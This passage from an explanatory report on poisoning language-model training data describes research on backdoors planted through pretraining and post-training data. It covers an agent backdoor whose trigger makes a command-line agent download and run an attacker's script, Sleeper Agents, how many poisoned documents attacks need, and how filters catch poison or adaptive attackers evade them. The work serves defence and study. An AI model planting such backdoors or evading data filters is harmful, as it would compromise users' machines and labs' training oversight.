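Simulated post-training worked much better. The team fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. They also used fine-tuning to plant the same backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Training that model on a hundred of these German-English examples brought the rate below 30 per cent.

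However, the team knew that the poisoned models wrongly answered in German, and chose these examples to train them to answer in English. A lab that doesn't know what an attacker planted can't do this deliberately. Ordinary safety training does teach models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why Zhang's backdoor for unlocking harmful answers mostly disappeared. But no standard training set teaches a model to avoid one particular computer command that nobody suspects.

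### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor of that kind in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using command-line agents, which are models whose output a computer runs as instructions. The planted behaviour was to output a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can replace the script at any time, and so could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

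The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. They trained it first to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally on shell tasks that software could check.

One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, for instance on a web page it reads. The other was a type of file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not need to do anything more once the agent was in use. In tests, the backdoor worked about as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data as on paths that had, because the model had learned the general pattern.

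The team compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command, and others stated the connection as a fact in ordinary technical prose. The prose was far more effective. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts after training on prose and on 3.2 per cent after training on imitation conversations. The team suggests that post-training replaces a learned way of responding but does not correct a false belief. The more effective poison is also harder to screen out of a forum feed, where technical prose is normal and a transcript of an agent at work would stand out.

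### One success in 32 tries

The figure of 92.7 per cent is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, not the share of all answers that contained it. The agent's answers involved some randomness, so they could differ between attempts. The researchers chose this measure because an agent in real use meets a trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. The table gives both shares for models trained on the prose version of the poison.

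| Trigger | Model size | Share of single answers | At least once in 32 tries | Range over three training runs (32 tries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
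| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

The gap between the two measures also shows that the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts. With the rare string, 1.8 per cent of the largest model's answers contained the command. If every answer had the same independent chance of containing it, about 44 per cent of prompts would have at least one success in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, so on about nine prompts out of ten, the rare string produced the command in none of the 32 tries.

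The file path is dangerous by either measure, since the largest model produced the command in half of its single answers. Hu and colleagues searched the models' answers for the command and did not attack anyone's computer. Another language model judged a sample for them and rated 98.5 per cent of the commands triggered by file paths as able to run as written. A system that asks a person to approve downloads, or runs the agent in a sealed environment, could still prevent a command from doing damage.

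Clean post-training made this backdoor easier to observe. Before post-training, the file-path trigger worked on an average of 30.2 per cent of prompts across three training runs of the largest model, with individual runs ranging from 1.3 to 85.0 per cent. The average rose to 92.0 per cent after the first stage of post-training and barely changed in the later stages, probably because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. A lab that tested for backdoors only at the end of pretraining might therefore have seen the trigger work rarely in one of these models and often in another.

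Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model of the same size. After post-training, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers when the trigger was absent; clean models never produced it.

### What happened with fewer documents

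At 0.1 per cent of the training text, the poison was roughly 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. The team also tried smaller amounts, but computing costs limited them to one training run for each. The smaller models in the table have less training text because the team matched the amount of text to model size in these runs.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | At least once in 32 tries |
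|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 100 billion | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 100 billion | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 40 billion | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Either | 250 | 40 billion | 0% |
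| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 15 billion | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | File path | 2,500 | 15 billion | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | Either | 250 | 15 billion | 0% |

According to the abstract, the attack's success rate stays above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent, which refers to the run with 2,500 documents. In that run, 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4 per cent) produced the command, in about 22 of 32,000 answers. The same tasks never produced it without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak.

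These runs are too noisy to show how success depends on the number of documents. In the largest model, 2,500 documents did slightly better than 50,000. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 per cent with 50,000 documents, but models of that size averaged only 4.0 per cent across the three main runs, which used ten times as much poison and two and a half times as much text. Luck in a single run could explain much of this, as could the smaller amount of clean text.

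The largest gap in the results concerns the more dangerous trigger, the file path. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it failed completely with 250 documents and succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts with about 500,000. The team tested no amounts in between, so fewer than 500,000 may have been enough.

### Are 250 and 500,000 in conflict?

Hu's runs with 250 documents used much less poisoned text than Souly's, which could explain why they seem not to replicate Souly's result. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about eight times the length of Hu's. The fairer comparison is between Hu's 2,500 documents, which contained about 500,000 tokens, and Souly's 250, which contained 420,000.

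Despite the similar dose, Souly's models reliably broke down into gibberish, while Hu's agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. One difference is that Souly measured the backdoor straight after pretraining and Hu after full post-training. The agent's behaviour was also harder to produce. Almost any disordered output counts as gibberish, whereas Hu's agent had to reproduce an exact command and address, in a format that did not appear in the poisoned data, when the user had asked for something else.

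The evidence so far supports the view that changing a simple behaviour takes a constant number of poisoned examples. Hu's study does not show whether this holds for an agent that runs commands, because its main experiments gave every model the same amount of training text and its smaller experiments mostly produced zeros.

At the illustrative survival rate of 5.5 per cent, someone posting to a licensed feed would need about 45,000 posts to get 2,500 documents into the training set, or 125 a day for a year. A patient operator with many accounts could do that. Getting 500,000 documents in would take about nine million posts, which would be hard to hide from even a careless platform. The main uncertainty for a lab is how many documents, between 2,500 and 500,000, the file-path attack needs to work.

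Both studies suggest that having larger models does not make a lab safer. Souly found that extra clean data did not make the poison less effective, and Hu found that larger models were more vulnerable when the poison and training text were the same. Average success with the file path rose from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent as the models grew.

### False claims without a trigger

A company promoting a supplement wants the model to recommend it to everyone. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., Nature Medicine, 2025) tested a similar problem by replacing a small part of a model's training text with medical misinformation generated by another language model. In one experiment, about 2,000 articles on vaccines made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent. The articles cost about five dollars to generate, and the model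 trained on them produced 4.8 per cent more harmful content. Poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

This attack was cheap, but it had a much smaller effect than a successful backdoor. A likely reason is that a false claim about vaccines has to compete with a great many accurate pages, and a larger training set will usually contain more of them. An invented trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document trains the model to respond to it differently. Souly's constant count may therefore not hold for claims that the rest of the web contradicts.

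This might also apply to claims about subjects with little coverage on the web. A new peptide or an obscure software library may have only a few hundred pages about it, many of them written by its seller, so a few hundred planted comments could make up most of a model's training data on the subject. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted fit this account only loosely, because there is plenty of text about Boeing and Airbus, and most of the shift in preferences faded after post-training on clean data.

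### When the poison is in the post-training data

Hu's team assumed throughout that post-training data was clean, which may not hold if a lab takes some of it from a feed. Souly and colleagues also tested poisoning at this stage. They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had almost no effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

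They fitted a formula to the results, in which S is the attack success rate, n the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and S climbs towards 86 per cent. By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and only about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact constants should be given little weight. In a similar test with GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80 per cent, again with anything from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total.

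The number of poisoned examples needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the weights. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the number needed to pass 80 per cent rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. An attacker does not know what rate a lab uses, so they would have to plant extra examples to be safe.

The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when mixed in evenly. When the team put all of it at the start, fine-tuning on 100,000 further clean examples reduced the attack success rate nearly to zero. A lab that wants to use forum answers in post-training could therefore train on them first and on its most trusted examples afterwards. Relying on that alone would be unwise, because Hu's agents kept a backdoor from pretraining even after five passes through about 144,000 clean examples.

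Security teams have begun to treat post-training data as a way for attackers to compromise coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post by Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a user's machine. Only the datasets are a concern here, because a content feed does not deliver checkpoints.

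A lab could notice an attack at this stage if it made the model worse at its ordinary job. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents built on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, measures stealth by comparing the poisoned model's performance on clean coding tasks with that of a clean version. The study combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Someone who can only post on a forum does not control how a lab scores its models, so they probably could not use a feed to carry out an attack that depends on the scoring.

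### Larger models and subtler behaviour

The largest model in Souly's pretraining experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, about forty times larger, 250 of the same poisoned documents would make up roughly one token in 24 million. The trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters gives no reason to expect a sudden change, but Anthropic acknowledges it is unclear how far the pattern continues.

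*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, found that backdoors deliberately built into Claude models were more likely to survive safety training in larger models. But the researchers inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data they fully controlled, and a few hundred forum posts might have a weaker effect on a model of the same size.

Neither Souly nor Hu reproduced "midtraining", a stage at the end of pretraining in which many commercial labs now give extra weight to text they consider high quality. Content that a lab has paid for is an obvious candidate. Planted posts in a licensed feed could then appear several times near the end of pretraining, with less training on clean text afterwards to weaken their effect. However, a lab might check its midtraining data more carefully.

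Little is known about whether poisoning can produce subtler behaviour. Hu's agent repeated a fixed command, which is relatively easy to recognise. A coding assistant that added a different small security flaw to each project would be much harder to catch, and the researchers say they did not show that pretraining poison can produce one. Such an attack may need far more documents, because the model would have to learn a general habit of inserting flaws, adapt it to unfamiliar code and hide it in all other circumstances.

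Anthropic argues that the low number of poisoned documents needed is less useful to attackers than it may seem, because their main difficulty is getting any chosen text into a training set. It points out that someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer. The argument is reasonable for the open web but weaker for a licensed feed, where the attacker knows which site to post on.

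## What does AI-generated spam do when nobody intends an attack?

A licensed feed delivers AI-generated posts along with everything else, and enough of them might make a model worse in general. Most spammers are not trying to change a model, and neither are people who use a chatbot to write faster. Without a chosen trigger, their posts are unlikely to install a backdoor.

### How much of a licensed feed is AI-written?

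The best recent figures for Reddit come from Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software. Between April and June 2026, its browser extension recorded, with users' permission, about a million posts they scrolled past on five platforms. The Decoder reported that the software classed 3 per cent of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words as fully AI-generated, and 13 per cent of longer ones. The share for Reddit as a whole was 4.4 per cent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Replies made up 72 per cent of the Reddit sample, and 98 per cent of them were classed as human, which implies that AI wrote roughly one in ten posts that start a thread.

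The sample reflects what people who install an AI detector read, and it leaves out anything under 50 words. Pangram's competitor GPTZero gives a similar figure for Reddit on its website, 4.8 per cent. A third vendor, Originality.ai, put the share at 14.7 per cent of posts in 2025, according to nss magazine's *Is Reddit the last truly social space?* If that figure covers only posts that start a thread, it is not far from Pangram's.

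Academic estimates are lower, partly because they are older and stricter. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined nine million long comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. It counted a comment as machine-written only if its detector gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. It found little AI text overall, but the monthly share peaked at 8.5 per cent in r/teenagers and 6.3 per cent in r/askscience. Readers voted on these comments much as they did on human ones, so a lab could not remove them by keeping only popular comments.

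*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared 223,775 comments across 149 communities and found that machine-like text had grown no faster where people ask for information than elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring about the threads a lab would most want, but the comparison could not detect a rise that happened everywhere at once.

The best figures for Wikipedia cover new articles by beginners. Wiki Education, a charity that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles written through its programmes since 2022. It flagged 178 (5.8 per cent), according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimated a much smaller effect on Wikipedia's articles, about 1 per cent in certain categories.

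*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI use in about 9 per cent of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. Most of the flagged articles were in small local papers, whereas the large licences have gone to publishers such as News Corp and *The New York Times*.

No comparable recent figure seems to exist for Stack Overflow. The site banned AI-written answers in December 2022. The following year, its owner restricted moderators from removing answers they suspected were AI-written, saying that detectors wrongly flagged too many human authors. Many moderators went on strike.

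All these shares are low compared with the open web's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 24 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive contained text that AI had written or edited. The figure was 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, those that other well-connected sites link to, which include Wikimedia. It was 27.5 per cent on the least central sites, mostly small businesses and personal pages.

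### Why detectors mislabel human text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that text written by a model is more predictable to it. But people also write predictably when they follow a set form, as in a legal notice or a product description. Other detectors are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, and can rely on features that have little to do with who wrote the text.

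Visokay and colleagues measured how often detectors wrongly flag human text by running them on pages archived before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text. They had set Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's software, to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human text in a standard test. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the archived pages that were only in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. The errors were concentrated on particular sites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. A feed that delivers posts without the surrounding page might avoid some of these errors.

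A writer's style can also affect whether a detector flags their text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detector scores rose with the share of long and academic words, though the sample seems to have included AI rewrites, so some of the high scores were probably correct. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran a detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of the rest. The difference is small, and the detector was an old one built to recognise GPT-2, but a lab that deletes every flagged post could remove a larger share of some groups' writing than of others'.

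When AI text is uncommon, even a modest false-positive rate can make a lab delete more human posts than AI posts. Suppose AI wrote 500 posts out of 10,000, and a detector catches 72 per cent of AI text, as Open Pangram did on fully generated English. It would flag 360 of the AI posts. If it also flagged 4.5 per cent of the 9,500 human posts, that would add about 428, so more than half of the posts the lab deleted would be human.

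Paid detectors make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Visokay's team ran Pangram's commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. But it can miss AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI content with an earlier commercial version, which labelled 31.4 per cent of them as human. GPTZero missed about the same share. The study assumed AI had written every article, which may not be true. If Pangram missed as much on Reddit, the real share there would be about 6.4 per cent instead of 4.4.

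Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a sensible use of these tools. The charity treats a flag as a reason for someone to check the text, not as proof.

### How rare knowledge disappears

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Suppose 1,000 forum posts discuss why a certain boiler won't light, and two of them mention a rare cause. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new posts, which are the only text the next model is trained on. On average, two of the new posts will mention the rare cause, but by chance there might be four, or none. The probability of none is

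0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

If there are none, the rare cause is lost permanently, because no later model will be trained on it. The table shows how the risk builds up, with a more common cause for comparison.

| Generation | Chance that a cause in 2 of 1,000 posts has vanished | Chance that a cause in 20 of 1,000 posts has vanished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 54% | 0.2% |
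| 10 | 71% | 3% |

Real models may lose rare cases faster, since they often favour common answers more strongly than their training text does.

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with their 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When they kept 10 per cent of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

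Gerstgrasser and colleagues pursued that last result in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that new text on the web joins the old text and does not replace it. They worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulates, the multiple is

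1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models showed the same contrast. In the boiler example, accumulation would leave 11,000 posts after ten generations. The two original posts would still be there, although in the worst case the rare cause would have gone from one post in 500 to one in 5,500.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) supports a more qualified view than the earlier work. It showed, again for regression, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This happens because more data averages out random errors but not a bias that all the synthetic examples share. Chatbots share habits and mistakes, so the result may be relevant to forums, but nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model trained on forum posts.

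### Why the newest text is the problem

Accumulation protects a lab only if it has old text to keep. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reported signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language web pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. A month later, Visokay's figure for English-only pages was 32.8 per cent. Both teams used Open Pangram, but Visokay's team used settings that flagged more text, and it also corrected for what the detector missed. A feed consists largely of the newest text, where the Pew report found AI authorship to be more common.

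Suppose a lab holds ten equal years of Reddit text, with no AI text in the first nine years and 4.4 per cent in the last. AI text then makes up 0.44 per cent of the whole collection. If the lab uses the latest year ten times in training to make the model more current, the share rises to 2.3 per cent. Neither figure seems alarming, and a lab that keeps its older copies is in a very different position from the experiment in which successive models, each trained on the previous one's output, ended up producing text about jackrabbits.

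New subjects are more exposed to AI-generated spam. A software library released this spring, for example, has no human discussion from before ChatGPT for a model to learn from. Some of the answers about it may also be guesses from chatbots that had no training data on it. Accumulation helps least with new subjects, yet labs buy a feed largely to learn about them.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

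Labs also train on AI-written text deliberately. Synthetic data made up 40 per cent of the pretraining mix for Microsoft's Phi-4, and the model beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of that text, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and found that, with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given level of performance five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on textbooks written by a model worked noticeably worse.

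These results are a good reason to judge text by its quality instead of its origin. A chatbot's correct answer about a boiler is more useful than a person's wrong one, and deleting every suspected AI post would also remove some human writing.

But a lab that makes its own synthetic text chooses the model and the instructions, and can check the answers before training on them. It doesn't know which model or instructions produced a spammer's posts, or whether anyone checked them. Quality is also hard to judge when the writing is fluent. In the flagged Wikipedia articles, the more common problem was a plausible sentence that cited a real source that did not support it. Invented sources were fairly rare. Wiki Education's staff spent considerable time cleaning up the unsupported sentences, most of which would probably pass a filter that scores prose style.

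A lab also has a commercial reason to object to this spam, since it can generate its own chatbot text cheaply and gains little from paying a platform for more.

### How much damage does a given amount of bad text do?

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how general quality falls as the share of bad text rises. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with different amounts of poison, then compared each with a clean model trained in the same way. Their measure of damage, Δ, is the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

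Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, C sets the scale of the damage, and the exponent a determines how much a lab gains from removing part of the spam.

| Exponent a | Damage avoided by removing half the spam | Damage avoided by removing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |

Even a mediocre filter is worth having if the exponent is 2, but if it is 0.5, a lab that removes 90% of the spam still suffers almost a third of the original damage.

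Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. It treats a fully trained model like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. A little bad text moves the ball sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the ball's height rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers, so they looked for a reason the bowl picture might fail.

They explain this with a simplified regression model that compares features with many clean examples to features with only a few. Many clean examples dilute the bad ones. When a feature has only a few, a single bad example can overwhelm them, so the damage depends on how many features the poison reaches. In one version of this model, the exponent was 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 with scarce data. If language models behave similarly, spam would do the most damage on subjects with little coverage, as model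 collapse does.

The values 2 and 0.5 come from theory, not from measurements on language models. In the models the team trained, the exponent changed during training, and it was higher in larger models once each had finished its planned training. A lab therefore can't use an exponent from these small models to decide how much filtering a much larger one needs.

The poison was also very different from natural spam. Each sample imitated a chat that opened with one odd character repeated ten times, followed by random text or a passage translated into French. A model might learn to predict nonsense only after that opening, which would limit the harm to its other output. Spam has no such opening, so its effects might spread more widely, but it is also mostly grammatical and could do less harm per word. Perplexity would not reflect some of the harm, because a model can predict ordinary prose very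 well and still give the wrong reason for a boiler fault.

### Sources that go stale or narrow

A source can mislead a model even when no spam is involved. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's xAI launched in October 2025. It appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026. In August, more than 13,000 corrections from users were still waiting for review, and the site still described SpaceX as a private company after its stock market listing. Other AI systems kept citing Grokipedia, and one analysis estimated about 356,000 citations in all.

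A lab with a feed of changes can easily notice when the changes suddenly stop, whereas a crawler finds the same polished pages whether or not anyone maintains them. A gradual decline is harder to spot. If experienced members leave a forum and a few enthusiasts or sellers keep posting, the records still arrive on time and in the right format, but they reflect a narrower range of opinion. Counting active authors and corrections in each community would reveal more than counting posts.

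The lab's own purchases can narrow its data too. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records with a $10 million bid, though the sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. Companies that are doing well rarely sell their internal email, so a model trained on such collections to learn about office life would get far more examples from failed firms than from successful ones. A spam filter would not detect this skew, because every message could be genuine and written by a person.

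## How well can filters remove poisoned content before training?

Nobody at a lab can read ten million new forum posts, so labs have to use software to filter out the poisoned ones. Two measures of a filter's accuracy are its recall, the share of poisoned posts it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean posts it flags.

If a filter has recall r, an attacker has to post 1/(1 − r) times as much to get the same amount through. An attacker who needs 250 posts to survive would have to write 2,500 against a filter with 90 per cent recall, and 25,000 against one with 99 per cent. These figures assume the attacker doesn't test posts against the filter first. Many filters are public, so an attacker could test drafts on one and post only those that pass. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from knowing which filters a lab uses.

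Suppose 250 of the ten million posts are poisoned, and a filter has 99 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It flags 248 poisoned posts and about 10,000 clean ones, so only one flagged post in 41 is poisoned. The lab can delete all the flagged posts without losing much data, since they make up about a thousandth of the feed. Checking them by hand would take about 170 hours at a minute each. The lab also can't tell from the number of flagged posts whether anyone is poisoning the feed, because the filter would flag about 10,000 even if none were poisoned.

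### Copies and prose style

Deduplication software removes repeated text. A common method, MinHash, splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares small fingerprints of them, so it also finds near copies. This works against a spammer who pastes one advertisement under fifty threads, but it does little against text that differs each time, which a chatbot can write very cheaply.

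In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl's archives from the first half of 2026 for the output of tools that people use against AI crawlers. Deduplication reduced 179 stored copies from one blogger's trap to 55 different documents, because the trap reused a small pool of pages. Poison Fountain, which supplies deliberately faulty code, and Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, generate new text almost every time, so deduplication removed only 16 of their 525 stored pages.

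Quality filters mainly assess the form of a text. Some are simple rules about length, symbols and punctuation. Others are classifiers, small models trained to predict a score such as how educational a page is. Researchers collected 2,000 responses from the Poison Fountain service. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error of fact, logic or programming in 68 per cent of them. Yet 93.6 per cent of the service's code passed the filters built for StarCoder2, an open coding model, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of faulty code in the sample only from 66.5 to 65.2 per cent.

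Less of the service's prose passed the filters. The table shows how much remained after each of three public recipes for turning Common Crawl into training text.

| Type of text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Most of these removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter. They had little to do with errors, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often. A classifier of educational value scored Poison Fountain's prose slightly higher on average than the text in FineWeb. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) makes a related criticism of such classifiers and warns that malicious actors could exploit their weaknesses to promote an agenda.

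Zhang and Jiang's team also found one page from Nepenthes, an anti-AI tool, in the public FineWeb pretraining dataset. The language filter had rated the page's nonsense as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. One page among the 443 million documents the team searched can hardly have changed a model.

A lab can run code, which is a better check than judging its style. The team recommends verifying that the functions a program imports exist and that the program behaves as it should. A lab could do this for many Stack Overflow answers, but it has no equivalent test for a water filter recommendation.

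### Examples that look unusual

Anomaly detectors learn what ordinary examples look like and flag those that differ most. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested three of them on 5,040 clean maths questions and answers mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Each poisoned example resembled normal maths material but was meant to make a model reveal other contributors' questions. They let each detector flag 2 per cent of the data, which was about the true share of poison. A real lab would not know that share.

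The best result came from a detector called CVDD when it examined only the answers. It caught 38.8 per cent of the poison, and 36.9 per cent of what it flagged was poisoned (a figure known as precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.378

The researchers tried nine combinations of detector and text. Five found no poison, including CVDD when it examined only the questions.

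If a filter caught 38.8 per cent of poisoned posts, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to submit about 410. At the same error rates, a lab filtering ten million posts would delete almost 130,000 clean ones to catch 97 of 250 poisoned ones.

Filters can also examine how each example would change the model. A gradient records how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given text. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split each example's gradient into separate directions and measured how evenly its strength was spread among them. The strength was spread more evenly in poisoned examples than in ordinary ones, where a few directions dominated. The team attributes this to poisoned examples having to preserve the normal task while adding a hidden response.

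Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an older Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of attack. Their filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and none of the backdoors worked afterwards. It also flagged many clean examples. On one dataset its F1 scores averaged about 0.71, which, given its perfect recall, means it discarded roughly 9 per cent of the clean data.

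At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one machine could screen ten million posts in two to six days, which is manageable for a feed. It is less certain that the method would find any poison there, because all four attacks in the tests taught the model to end its answer with the same invitation to click a link, which is very different from a short factual answer. Poison also made up 10 per cent of the data in the main tests and at least 1 per cent in the others.

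### Patterns across the whole dataset

A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, reasoned that this should leave patterns across a dataset even when each example looks harmless, and built a filter for images paired with text. The filter ranks every example on six measures, such as whether its phrases recur beside dissimilar pictures and whether its caption is unlike those of similar pictures. It then looks for examples near the top of several rankings and sets the number to remove without knowing what share of the data is poisoned.

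Across 19 attack set-ups, the TraceGuard filter removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data. The rival filter that caught the most poison removed 46.9 per cent of it, along with 23.0 per cent of the clean data. In models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack succeeded no more than 1 per cent of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups, although one of those 13 attacks had barely worked to begin with.

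Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. In one set-up, the filter removed 91 per cent of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. When the team removed all of the poison in a separate check, the success rate fell to under 2 per cent. If an attacker plants twelve times as much poison as necessary, a filter that removes 91 per cent of it still leaves enough for the attack to work.

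The low poison rate in a feed would make filtering much harder. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, TraceGuard missed the attack at every rate they tested below 5 per cent. The rate in the example of ten million posts is 0.0025 per cent, one two-thousandth of that threshold. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 20 per cent of datasets that contained no poison.

The team then simulated attackers who knew how the filter worked. By varying the wording, these attackers cut the filter's recall on one attack to about 13 per cent. Another attack escaped detection almost completely after changes to its images and wording, but those changes also cut its success rate from 87 to 8 per cent when no filter was used.

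Five of TraceGuard's six measures compare images with text, so it cannot run unchanged on forum threads. A text version might compare a reply with the question above it, or with the author's earlier posts. It would have to avoid flagging honest repetition, since hundreds of people may independently complain about the same faulty phone battery in the same week. Nobody appears to have tested such a version on a pretraining feed.

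### Tracing an answer back to its sources

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular example were missing from its training data. For a training example z and a test question with its answer, q, the usual estimate is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the loss gradients for the training example z and the test answer q, and H describes how the training loss curves around the model's final weights. A high score means training on z should have made q more probable.

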